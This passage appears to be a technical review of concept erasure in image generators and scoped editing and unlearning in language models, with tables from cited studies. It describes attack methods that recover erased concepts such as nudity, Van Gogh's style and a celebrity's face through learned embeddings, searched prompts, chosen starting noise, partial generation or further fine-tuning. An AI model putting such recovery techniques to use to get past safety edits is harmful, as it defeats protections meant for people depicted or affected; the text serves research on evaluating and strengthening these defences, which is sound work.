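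Testing the parts of a combined description separately is necessary but may not be enough. For example, a prompt for a family dinner where the father has a beer and his daughter drinks milk includes both a child and beer, and it should still work. An edit that kept children and beer out of the same picture would pass the separate tests but fail on this prompt.

Erasing a single concept from a model can also remove a harmless concept that usually appears with it. In examples from *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), three models with "nudity" erased, including ones edited with AdvUnlearn and AGE, failed to generate a person from the prompt "A person".

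## Reaching an erased concept through embeddings instead of words

Synonyms, translations and descriptions are all text, and text can produce only some of the inputs that an image generator can process. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 words and word fragments, and it first replaces each one in the prompt with a fixed vector of 768 numbers. Any phrasing of a request therefore becomes a sequence of vectors from that fixed set. The later layers would accept any 768 numbers, so someone who can supply vectors directly has a practically unlimited choice of inputs.

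An edit can work for every word a tester tries and still fail for a vector that lies between or beyond those words, as one version of the exact edit for class labels did. In 2023, Pham, Marshall and colleagues found that embeddings learned from pictures of the target could bring back supposedly erased concepts. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) build on this finding in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, where they ask whether such concepts are still in the model and what evidence would settle the question.

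### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of what an erasure does. Bayes' rule gives a compact way to state the difference:

probability of picture x given prompt c ∝ probability of x with no prompt × probability of c given x

In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit disturbs the last factor, so the prompt no longer steers the model towards the target. The model can still draw the target if something else steers it there. In "destruction-based removal", the edit makes the model less likely to draw the target even with no prompt. The old prompt still steers in the same direction, but the target is now so unlikely that the model draws something similar instead.

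If an edit works by avoidance, its radius depends on which inputs the developer thought of. If it works by removal, no input of any kind should bring the target back. The two accounts predict different observations:

| Test | Avoidance | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a vector or prompt that produces the target | Succeeds | Fails |
| Give the model a partly finished picture of the target | It completes the target | It draws something else |
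| Add noise while the picture forms | The target sometimes returns | The target stays away |
| Prompt with the erased name | Varied pictures | The same substitute each time |
| Prompt for similar concepts | Little damage | More damage |

Finding an embedding that produces an erased concept doesn't prove that the model retained it. Researchers developed learned embeddings to make image generators draw new things, such as a particular user's belongings, so the embedding itself may supply some of the target's appearance. A failed search is also inconclusive, because the search may have been poor. The other tests matter because they don't depend on finding a special input.

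### What each test recovered

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and three artists' styles. Four of the methods were UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD. The other three were gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO. Gradient ascent runs the model's ordinary training in reverse on 500 pictures of the target. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the target more readily, then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and uses them to erase the concept more thoroughly.

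The next table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target object. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised other objects that the model should still draw. The classifier recognised the target in 78.0% of the unedited model's pictures.

| Method | Erased name | Learned embedding | Searched prompt | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
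| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

All seven methods would look nearly perfect if tested only on names. Given a learned embedding, the model edited with UCE drew the target almost as often as the unedited model did when given the target's name. RECE resisted prompts found by search quite well but not learned embeddings, so a method that withstands hostile text won't necessarily withstand embeddings. The three methods that withstood learned embeddings also did the most damage to the model's ability to draw other objects.

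In the next tests, Lu and colleagues kept the original prompt. In one, the unedited model ran the first five or ten of 50 steps, and the edited model finished the picture. In another, they added extra noise after every step, made 24 versions of each picture and kept the one that best matched the target.

| Method | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|
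| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task Vector | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The unfinished picture doesn't determine the result by itself, because the model edited with gradient ascent started from the same kind of picture and almost never completed the target. The noise test is less demanding than it sounds, because even a standard sampler (the procedure that runs the denoising steps) that adds ordinary amounts of noise produced the target in 16.9% of pictures for UCE, 20.4% for ESD-x and 13.0% for ESD-u. Some of the further increase in the noise test may come from keeping the best of 24 attempts.

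Lu and colleagues also covered the middle of a picture of the target and asked each edited model to fill it in. The classifier recognised the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. These figures are not very informative, because the covered square was only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier was also given the rest. CLIP scores for the square alone, which are more useful, fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector, which had withstood learned embeddings, could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

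In the published version of the study, Lu and colleagues added a test in which a small classifier steers the unfinished picture towards the target. According to Papernotes' summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, this recovered the target in 47.8% of pictures for ESD-x, 45.6% for UCE, 33.3% for RECE, 30.2% for Task Vector, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. Adding noise as well raised the figure to 75.6% for UCE and 20.3% for STEREO, but only to 4.1% for gradient ascent. Like learned embeddings, the steering supplies some information about what the target looks like.

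Finally, they looked at what each model drew for the erased name as the edit grew stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one substitute, while ESD produced varied pictures, as expected under the two accounts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes give a consistent substitute too. The CLIP scores for the erased name fit the same pattern, with the highest for gradient ascent (24.3) and Task Vector (23.1). This suggests the name still led these models to draw something similar to the erased concept.

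Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is strong for UCE and ESD, which failed nearly every test, and gradient ascent comes closest to removal. Neither avoidance nor removal fully explains the other three. STEREO, for example, almost never completed the target after five steps but completed it in a fifth of pictures after ten. It also had the lowest CLIP score for the erased name, 19.6, although removal should leave the pull of the name intact.

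### Training against the vectors that bring a concept back

STEREO and AdvUnlearn both search for such vectors during the erasure and train the model to stop responding to them. The search takes a lot of computation because it has to test each candidate vector on many random combinations of noise and denoising step, and searches that use less computation find worse vectors.

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured this on three partly erased models. With 100 random samples, the vectors produced pictures with an average CLIP score of 26.22 for the target, compared with 23.79 with a single sample. Their method, S-GRACE, also uses one sample but rewards vectors that the original text encoder places close to the target, which raised the score to 24.73. It then trains the encoder to move these vectors only as far as necessary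 from the target's old meaning, while preserving its encodings of a set of related prompts.

S-GRACE takes four minutes to erase a concept, and Yin and colleagues report that it resists attacks better than earlier methods and keeps image quality higher. But the reward that reduces the computation needed for the search also narrows it, so training is less likely to find a vector that produces a Van Gogh-style image without resembling his name in the encoder. And because S-GRACE edits only the text encoder, it can't affect a vector that someone feeds directly into the image-generating network.

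*M-ErasureBench* (2025) argues more broadly that defences trained on hostile prompts remain limited to text. Image models also take starting noise as an input. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) found noise patterns from which edited models still produced high-quality pictures of erased concepts.

### Erasing with words and pictures together

Developers can also widen the target itself. In TICoE, which Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, introduced in April 2026, a language model writes varied prompts for the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". The software then trains on random blends of their embeddings:

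e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_N e_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

This covers the whole region between the prompts as well as the prompts themselves. The limit on the weights keeps the blends from drifting into vectors with unrelated meanings, which helps preserve unrelated concepts, but it also limits coverage. Blends of N prompts can vary in at most N − 1 independent directions, while a full prompt embedding in Stable Diffusion has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. Li and colleagues can add a little random noise to each blend, which extends the region slightly in the other directions.

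They also train on reference pictures of the target, because words alone miss some of what a concept looks like. But a model that learns from pictures to avoid the shape of a gun may also get worse at drawing a camera. TICoE processes each reference picture at three sizes to help separate the object from its surroundings and from things with a similar outline. Li and colleagues report that TICoE removes targets more precisely than earlier methods and preserves more of the lookalikes, which they measure with a new score for objects of similar shape or context.

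### Redirecting the picture instead of the prompt

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, go further and use pictures to define what to erase. For each picture of the target, they make a second one that keeps the scene but removes the target. A Van Gogh becomes a realistic image, Taylor Swift's face becomes that of an invented person, and a naked body gets clothes.

In ordinary training, the software mixes a picture P with noise n and the model learns to predict n:

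noisy picture = a × P + s × n

The numbers a and s set the proportions. VisualErase instead trains the model to predict whatever "noise" would leave the counterpart Q:

new target = (noisy picture − a × Q) ÷ s

Suppose one number in the picture is 2 and the corresponding number in the counterpart is 1. With a = 0.8, s = 0.6 and n = 0.5, the noisy value is 1.9. The model would normally predict 0.5, which gives the picture's value of 2. VisualErase trains it to predict (1.9 − 0.8) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.83, which gives the counterpart's value of 1.

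The model learns this both with the picture's prompt and with an empty one. *ACE* (2025) had already trained both predictions to stop people from adding an erased concept to existing pictures. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions for the counterparts unchanged.

Xiang and colleagues used seven attacks, including TINA+, which uses no text and works backwards from a picture to a starting pattern of noise. The table lists attack success rates for a learned embedding, then for TINA+.

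| Method | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% / 76% | 84% / 100% | 3.5% / 42.4% |
| ESD | 8% / 60% | 76% / 96% | 46.5% / 39.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 44% / 68% | not tested | 49.3% / 44.9% |
| STEREO | 4% / 46% | 0% / 94% | 0.7% / 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 0% / 0% | 0% / 6% | 0% / 0% |

Training a model to resist text prompts can leave it vulnerable to learned embeddings. With AdvUnlearn, none of five kinds of searched prompt brought back Van Gogh's style in more than 2% of cases, but a learned embedding did so in 44%. STEREO resisted both, but TINA+ still recovered Taylor Swift from it almost every time. The results for nudity are harder to interpret, because learned embeddings worked far better on the model edited with ESD than on the unedited one. The search for embeddings probably suited some models better than others.

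Most of the protection came from training with the empty prompt. When Xiang and colleagues trained only with the picture's own prompt, TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases. Training only with the empty prompt reduced this to 2%, and using both reduced it to zero. This supports Lu and colleagues' distinction, because TINA+ could still recover the style in most cases unless training changed how the model behaves without a prompt.

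The damage to ordinary pictures was moderate. For Van Gogh, the FID rose from 14.0 to 14.7 with VisualErase and 15.8 with STEREO. Without the part of the loss that protects the counterparts, it would have been 22.0. For nudity it rose to 15.5, and some pictures contained a blur where the model would have drawn a naked body. These scores come from 30,000 everyday captions, so they hardly measure the effect on close neighbours such as other painters with thick, swirling brushwork.

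The results cover one style, one celebrity and nudity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xiang also led the work on TINA+, the hardest of the seven attacks, so the team knew that attack well when it designed the defence.

### Who can supply these inputs

People who download a model's weights can use every input described here, including the vectors, the starting noise, the sampler and an image partly generated by the original model, which the edited model then finishes. They can also change the weights again. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that small changes often restored concepts erased with six methods, including ESD, UCE, MACE and AGE, and left the rest of the model largely unaffected.

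Users who type into a hosted service mostly can't do any of this, because the service computes the vectors from their text. They can still type a prompt that somebody else found by search, and if the service edits uploaded pictures, they can supply visual context. Keeping the weights private also protects less if the service lets users choose the starting noise. In *M-ErasureBench*, attackers without access to the edited weights recovered most of the tested categories more than half the time by supplying the starting noise with an empty prompt.

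How far a block needs to reach therefore depends on how the developer releases the model. If a service accepts only text, the block has to cover only what people can type, and a failure on a vector that no text produces is not an immediate danger. UCE might then be a better choice than STEREO because it preserves much more, provided it also blocks the synonyms and descriptions users are likely to try. If the weights are public, the block also has to cover arbitrary vectors and starting noise, and further training may undo even an edit that covers all of them.

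## Language-model edits with an explicit distance threshold

Most of the image edits described so far have no stated radius, so testers have to find out how far each one reaches by trying many prompts. Some language-model editors set the radius as a number. They leave the model's weights unchanged, keep each edit in a separate memory, and apply it to any input within a set distance of the stored input. Researchers have built them mainly to correct facts, but a developer could store a refusal instead of a corrected answer. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the memory, just as they can remove a filter.

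### How GRACE stores and applies an edit

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attached such a memory to one layer of a language model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that reached the layer when the model answered the original input wrongly. The value replaces the layer's output and is trained for 100 steps to make the model give the desired answer. The radius is the maximum distance from the key at which the value applies.

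For each new input, the software measures the straight-line distance from its activation to every key and picks the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, that key's value replaces the layer's normal output, and the later layers turn it into the stored answer. Otherwise the model continues as if unedited. In T5, a small question-answering model, the lookup made answers about a third slower.

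The developer chooses each new entry's starting radius. To test its effect, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 edits to T5, using some rewordings of each question as edits and holding others back. A larger starting radius gave more correct answers to the held-back rewordings but did more harm to what the model already knew. Edits in the middle layers carried over well to new rewordings, but edits in the last layer they tested hardly carried over.

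### When two regions meet

Suppose new entries start with a radius of 1.0 and the memory contains one key, for question A. Question B needs the same answer and lies 1.6 from A. Regions of radius 1.0 around A and B would overlap, so GRACE expands A's radius by 1.0, to 2.0, instead of adding a key for B. A's region now includes B.

Then question C arrives, 1.8 from A, and needs a different answer. GRACE adds a key for C and sets the radii of A and C to 0.9, half the distance between them. B is 1.6 from A, so it now falls outside A's region, and the model gets it wrong again. If B lies within 0.9 of C, it gets C's answer.

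Expansion keeps the memory small. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed only 137 keys for 1,000 edits to T5, because many of the questions had the same answer. But splitting regions can undo earlier edits. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, 2025) tested a memory that works this way on 300 edits, entering several paraphrases of each. They ended up with 1,554 entries, and counted 301 forgotten entries and 268 whose radius had to shrink.

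### When no threshold is right

Even a single edit may have no correct radius. Imagine that a developer has edited the answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". One paraphrase lies 0.9 from the stored key and another lies 1.4 away. An unrelated prompt that shares most of the words, about a different city, lies 1.1 away. These distances are invented, but they show the problem:

| Threshold | Paraphrase at 0.9 | Unrelated prompt at 1.1 | Paraphrase at 1.4 |
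|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | missed | left alone | missed |
| 1.0 | edited | left alone | missed |
| 1.2 | edited | wrongly edited | missed |
| 1.5 | edited | wrongly edited | edited |

No threshold classifies all three prompts correctly, because the unrelated prompt is closer to the edited prompt than one of the paraphrases is. A threshold of 1.0 is never worse than 1.2, and the choice between 1.0 and 1.5 depends on whether it is worse to miss a paraphrase or to include an unrelated prompt.

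GRACE's way of splitting regions wouldn't solve this. If the developer noticed the mistake and stored the unrelated prompt with its own correct answer, both radii would become 0.55. The unrelated prompt would then get the correct answer, but both paraphrases would fall outside the edit's radius.

### Closeness caused by shared words

Rizwan and colleagues found that "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can lie closer to the Pittsburgh edit than the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" does, even though the first prompt is about a different city. They call this lexical bias. It occurs because the activations partly reflect a prompt's words and their order.

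To measure how common this is, they took prompts from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts for testing editors. Each test case had an edit, one paraphrase and one unrelated prompt that shared many words with the edit. In the second layer of T5-small, the unrelated prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was in 46% of cases, so distance was barely better than chance at telling them apart. The share was 10% for GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 11% for Llama-2-7b (seven billion). They chose an early layer because the problem was worse in the middle layers.

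Their solution, PENME, changes the distances before setting a threshold. It passes each activation through a small two-layer network, called a projection, which they train on pairs of prompts. If d is the distance between the two projected activations, the loss for each pair is:

loss for an edit and its paraphrase = ½ × d²

loss for an edit and an unrelated prompt = ½ × max(0, m − d)²

The first formula pulls paraphrases towards the edit. The second pushes unrelated prompts away until they are at least a distance m from the edit. Different edits are also pushed apart, so that a paraphrase of one doesn't end up in the region of another.

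The projection was trained on 1,000 cases and tested on 500 others. The share of cases in which the unrelated prompt was closer fell from 46% to 6.4% for T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% for GPT2-XL and from 11% to 0% for Llama-2-7b.

### PENME's threshold

Each edit in PENME has its own threshold:

threshold = largest distance from the edit to any of its known paraphrases + τ

The margin τ allows for paraphrases that the developer didn't think of, which tend to lie slightly farther out than the known ones. Rizwan and colleagues chose it by trying values from 0.05 to 0.20. In the invented example, the formula wouldn't help without the projection. With both paraphrases known and τ = 0.1, the threshold would be 1.5, which would include the unrelated prompt at 1.1. But if the projection moved the paraphrases to 0.2 and 0.3 and the unrelated prompt to 1.2, the threshold would be 0.4, which would include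 both paraphrases and exclude the unrelated prompt.

The margin can't cover every case. For Llama-2-7b, the farthest paraphrase from its edit after projection was at a distance of 0.83 in training and 1.59 in testing, while the closest unrelated prompt was at 0.80 in training and 0.62 in testing. So the examples that the developer already has make the two groups look easier to separate than they are. Another option Rizwan and colleagues mention is to set the threshold just below the distance to the nearest known unrelated prompt, which would protect all the known unrelated prompts but might miss more paraphrases.

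### Results on CounterFact and zsRE

Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits from CounterFact and 1,000 from zsRE, a collection of questions with several rewordings each. They used paraphrases to test whether an edit also applied to other wordings of its prompt, and unrelated prompts to test whether the model's other outputs stayed the same.

| Model | Method | CounterFact coverage | CounterFact preservation | zsRE coverage | zsRE preservation |
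|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | GRACE | 0.140 | 0.860 | 0.993 | 0.730 |
| T5-small | PENME | 0.808 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 0.941 |
| GPT2-XL | GRACE | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| GPT2-XL | PENME | 0.875 | 0.847 | 0.940 | 0.957 |
| Llama-2-7b | GRACE | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.591 |
| Llama-2-7b | PENME | 0.906 | 0.869 | 0.966 | 0.987 |

On CounterFact, GRACE with Llama-2-7b changed the answer to the stored prompt and to almost no other prompts. PENME changed the answers to about nine tenths of the paraphrases, but also to about one in eight unrelated prompts.

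Lexical bias can't fully explain GRACE's near-zero coverage. In the early layer that Rizwan and colleagues examined, the paraphrase was closer to the edited prompt than the unrelated prompt was in 89% of the Llama cases, so a well-chosen threshold for each edit could have separated most of those pairs. They attribute GRACE's results to a very low threshold, and say they used default settings wherever a standard library supported the method, so the comparison doesn't show how well GRACE would do with its best threshold. GRACE's result for Llama-2-7b on zsRE may also come from a faulty run, because only 10% of the edits worked on their own prompts.

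PENME also had more information than GRACE, which is designed to work from the edit alone. PENME trained on several paraphrases of each edit and half of its unrelated prompts. In a stricter test, Rizwan and colleagues trained the projection on 2,000 other CounterFact examples and then froze it. For Llama-2-7b on CounterFact, coverage fell to 0.818 and preservation stayed at 0.871. The frozen projection transferred less well to a new style of question than to new facts. On zsRE, its coverage was 0.792 and its preservation 0.716, both well below the figures for a projection trained on zsRE itself.

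Training examples can widen or narrow an edit even without a threshold. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) describes 10,000 CounterFact edits made by ordinary further training of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Adding copies of each prompt with random text in front to the training data raised coverage from 62.1% to 92.5%, but preservation was only 38.0%. Also training on random facts that should stay the same raised preservation to 72.0% and coverage to 93.6%. These scores only require the model to assign the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer, so they are more lenient than PENME's.

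### Why zsRE is the easier test

A threshold looks better on zsRE than on CounterFact because zsRE's unrelated questions have little in common with the edits. They come from a separate collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. For an edit to "Which river system contains Laborec?", the unrelated question might be about where the surname Serrano comes from. CounterFact keeps the sentence and changes the subject, so it pairs the edit "The twin city of Cologne is" with "The twin city of London is".

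Rizwan and colleagues measured the difference by dividing the number of words two prompts share by the number of different words in the pair.

| Collection | Edit and paraphrase | Edit and unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.399 | 0.086 |
| CounterFact | 0.401 | 0.430 |

In CounterFact, an unrelated prompt shares slightly more words with the edit than a paraphrase does. In zsRE, counting shared words would be enough to tell the paraphrase from the unrelated prompt in most pairs, so high scores on zsRE don't show that an editor can distinguish a reworded question from a similar one about something else.

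Prompts that keep the edited subject but ask a different question can be even harder to leave unaffected. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, added such neighbours to CounterFact. For example, an edit that changes who the US president is should not change the answer to "Where does the president of the US live?" from "White House". They suspect that existing editing methods rely too much on recognising the subject.

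### Measuring from the centre, or from two examples

In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 100 paraphrases of each edit and measured distance from the centre of the paraphrases' embeddings rather than from a single sentence. This probably reduces the influence of any one sentence form, since the paraphrases arrange the words differently. If a new prompt is close enough to the centre, SAKE changes the model's activation with a mapping learned from prompts with the old answer and prompts with the new one.

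Scialanga and colleagues set SAKE's threshold to 6.75 for all CounterFact edits in both GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7b. This threshold can't be compared with PENME's, because the two methods measure distances between different embeddings. With Llama-2-7b, SAKE covered 82.0% of paraphrases and preserved 85.6% of unrelated answers. ROME, which uses a formula to edit the weights of one layer, covered 68.2% and preserved 93.5%. Raising SAKE's threshold increased coverage and reduced preservation, as it does for the other editors.

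SAKE also tries to cover the consequences of an edit, which GRACE leaves out. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, a model edited with GRACE to change its answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID would not update its answer about the second-to-last pandemic. To cover such consequences, Scialanga and colleagues generated extra prompts, such as "The son of the US president is" for an edit to the president's name, and used a threshold of 5.3 for Llama-2-7b. The model then answered 44.3% of one kind of two-step question correctly, compared with 27.5% for ROME, but kept its old answers to only 56.9% of questions about a different fact on the same subject.

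*BalancEdit*, a 2025 method for models that process images and text, uses two examples to give each edit its own radius. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) describes them as the same image with a reworded question, which the edit should cover, and a black image with the original question, which it should not. The radius is a weighted average of the distances to these two examples. With the Pittsburgh example's distances of 0.9 and 1.1, any such average would exclude the unrelated prompt but also miss the paraphrase at 1.4. *BalancEdit* (2025) presents the method as needing no extra training or outside knowledge, but the medical study had to choose the weighting separately for each model, with the best setting ranging from 0.05 to 0.2.

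### Results on larger models

GRACE's low coverage persists in larger and newer models. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) tested GRACE on zsRE with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It covered 1% to 6% of paraphrases while preserving essentially all unrelated answers. Other tests give GRACE much higher coverage. *LadderEdit* (2026) reports 39% after 100 edits to LLaMA-3-8B and 34% after 2,000, while *HoReN* reports 1% to 2% for the same model. Differences in the starting radius, the layer, the test questions or the scoring could each explain such a gap, so a coverage figure for GRACE is hard to interpret without those details.

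Fang and colleagues suspected that straight-line distance was the wrong measure. They argue that an activation vector's direction carries the prompt's meaning, while its length depends on details such as the wording and how long the prompt is. Their editor, HoReN, therefore scales every vector to length 1 and compares only the angle between them. The threshold becomes a minimum cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). With 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, this change alone raised coverage from 0.07 to 0.33 without measurably harming preservation.

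A further step raised it to 0.93. Before checking the threshold, HoReN moves the new input's vector a tenth of the way towards an average of the stored keys, in which the most similar keys count most. Suppose one key dominates the average and its cosine with the input is 0.80. The step raises the cosine to:

(0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1) ÷ √(0.9² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.80) ≈ 0.835

The input would now pass a threshold of 0.83. But when one key dominates like this, lowering the threshold to about 0.79 would admit the same inputs without the extra step. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed in this comparison, so part of the gain may simply come from a wider region. The step differs from lowering the threshold only when several keys influence the average, as they would for an input that resembles many edits about equally.

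On zsRE, HoReN's coverage and preservation stayed above 0.89 even after 50,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B. On WikiBigEdit, where the unrelated questions share subjects and relations with the edits, coverage was 0.75 to 0.77 and preservation was 0.63 to 0.68. Fang and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to more complicated prompts, but the drop also fits the contrast between zsRE and CounterFact, where preservation was also worse when the neighbours resembled the edits.

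The angle threshold also depends on the model. It was set at 0.80 to 0.85 for the LLaMA models and 0.55 to 0.60 for the Qwen models, so a developer who changed models would have to choose it again.

SoftEdit, the editor in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026), chooses its distance threshold automatically. It handles questions with several plausible answers. It uses the distances between stored questions to estimate how far apart unrelated questions usually are. Then it generates rewordings of the edits and picks the lowest threshold that still matches each rewording to its edit. If a new question falls within the threshold of a stored one, a small language model checks whether the two are paraphrases.

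On three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, SoftEdit gave an acceptable answer to 94% or 95% of reworded questions, but it changed 23% to 31% of the answers to unrelated questions, even with a tuned threshold and a paraphrase check. GRACE changed only 0% to 4% of the unrelated answers, but it gave an acceptable answer to just 9% to 35% of reworded questions and also failed on many of the original ones. Qiu and colleagues found that SoftEdit's paraphrase check helped preserve unrelated answers by catching differences that the embeddings missed.

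### Edits in other languages

An edit in one language often fails to carry over to another, but the evidence comes from editors that change weights rather than use a distance threshold. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested the same facts in four other languages. They used AlphaEdit, which restricts the weight change to directions that the model's existing knowledge uses little, and counted how often the new answer became more likely than the old one. The rate on CounterFact was 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

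The lower figures may overstate the transfer. A model that didn't know the fact in Hindi could prefer the new answer about half the time by chance, and the comparison doesn't include rates for the unedited model.

They also calculated how much of an English edit reaches a translated prompt. For ROME, if k₁ is the activation for the English prompt and k₂ the one for its translation, the share is:

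share = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) ÷ (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The matrix C describes the activations that the layer normally receives. The share of an edit that reaches other inputs has the same form here as in Kong and Chaudhuri's exact formula for class labels, with C⁻¹k₁ in place of u. This share peaked at about 0.4 in the earlier layers for German and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) found a similar separation with 1,010 facts, many of them from Chinese history and literature. They edited Llama3-8B with MEMIT, a weight-editing method. After 1,000 edits in Chinese, the model's accuracy on the new answers was 63.2% in Chinese and 19.6% in English. After English edits, it was 75.5% in English and 44.4% in Chinese. When they made each edit in both languages, accuracy was 63.2% in Chinese and 72.7% in English, almost the same as when they edited each language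 separately.

These results suggest that a distance-based editor will often miss a translated prompt if its regions are small enough to exclude English lookalikes. Storing a separate key for each language could help, but it would take more memory and make regions more likely to overlap. Rizwan and colleagues leave applying their projection across languages to future work.

### The scope of several edits together

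A set of edits could leave gaps even if each edit covered exactly the right region. Chen and colleagues point out that several edits together can imply things that none of them implies alone, so their combined scope is not the union of their individual scopes.

Suppose a model answers that Anna lives in London and Ben lives in Paris. One edit changes Anna's city to Rome, and another changes Ben's to Rome. Consider the question "Do Anna and Ben live in the same city?" After either edit alone, the answer is still no, because the other person does not live in Rome. The question is therefore outside the scope of each edit, but applying both changes the answer to yes.

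GRACE would probably get this wrong whatever its radii, because it finds the nearest key and applies at most one value. PENME, HoReN and SoftEdit also match each input to a single stored edit. Fang and colleagues list it as a limitation that HoReN treats edits as independent and can't reason across them.

Chen and colleagues' own editor, EREN, stores edits as sentences. For each question, it retrieves the five stored sentences with the most similar embeddings and asks a language model whether they help answer the question. If they do, the model answers from all five; otherwise, it answers from its own knowledge.

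On a harder version of CounterFact, EREN answered 96.9% of in-scope questions correctly and preserved 96.8% of answers to out-of-scope questions. SERAC, which uses a separate scope classifier, matched EREN on in-scope questions but preserved only 51.4% of out-of-scope answers. Without its separate relevance check, EREN preserved only 24.5%, because it kept using irrelevant notes.

EREN has no fixed radius, but embeddings still determine which edits the model reads. An edit that ranks sixth can't affect the answer, even if the question depends on it.

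## Unlearned facts asked about in other words

An editor such as GRACE gives the model a new answer, and a tester can check for it. Unlearning should remove the old answer, and its absence is harder to check. Testers usually ask one fixed question about each fact and count the correct answers. If the model gets the question wrong, it may have lost the fact, or that wording may no longer retrieve it.

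Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, designed a test to tell these apart. They compiled 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The answers are names, dates and places that a model is unlikely to guess. Three small language models each reworded every question five times. The researchers asked the tested model each of the 15 wordings twice, once alone and once after three other questions with their correct answers, which encourages it to answer. A fact counts as forgotten only if all 30 attempts fail.

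Singh and colleagues also changed how answers are marked. Many unlearning tests use ROUGE, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", then "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17. They had a language model judge the answers instead, and its verdicts on 360 of them closely matched those of six people.

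This test detected 76% of the facts in an unedited Llama-3.2-3B, 31 percentage points more than a test with one question per fact. A single question therefore misses much of a model's knowledge even before unlearning. After brief unlearning with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal activations for the target facts, the gap was 43 points.

### The average wording and the worst wording

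Suppose that each wording of a question retrieves a supposedly forgotten fact 5% of the time. The average over 15 wordings is then 5%. If the wordings succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is much higher:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

At the other extreme, if the same 5% of facts leak under every wording, the worst-case score is also 5%. Real wordings fall between these extremes. The unedited Llama model answered about 45% of the single questions correctly. At that rate, 15 independent wordings would have retrieved nearly every fact, but 30 attempts retrieved only 76%.

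The worst-case score can only rise as a tester adds wordings, so two scores are comparable only if they come from similar sets of wordings. Lucky guesses also raise it. A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random will almost certainly get at least one of 15 wordings right, so Singh and colleagues avoided such questions.

The average score estimates how often a fact leaks if users choose among the wordings at random. The worst-case score is better for requests to delete personal data, because one successful wording is enough to reveal the data.

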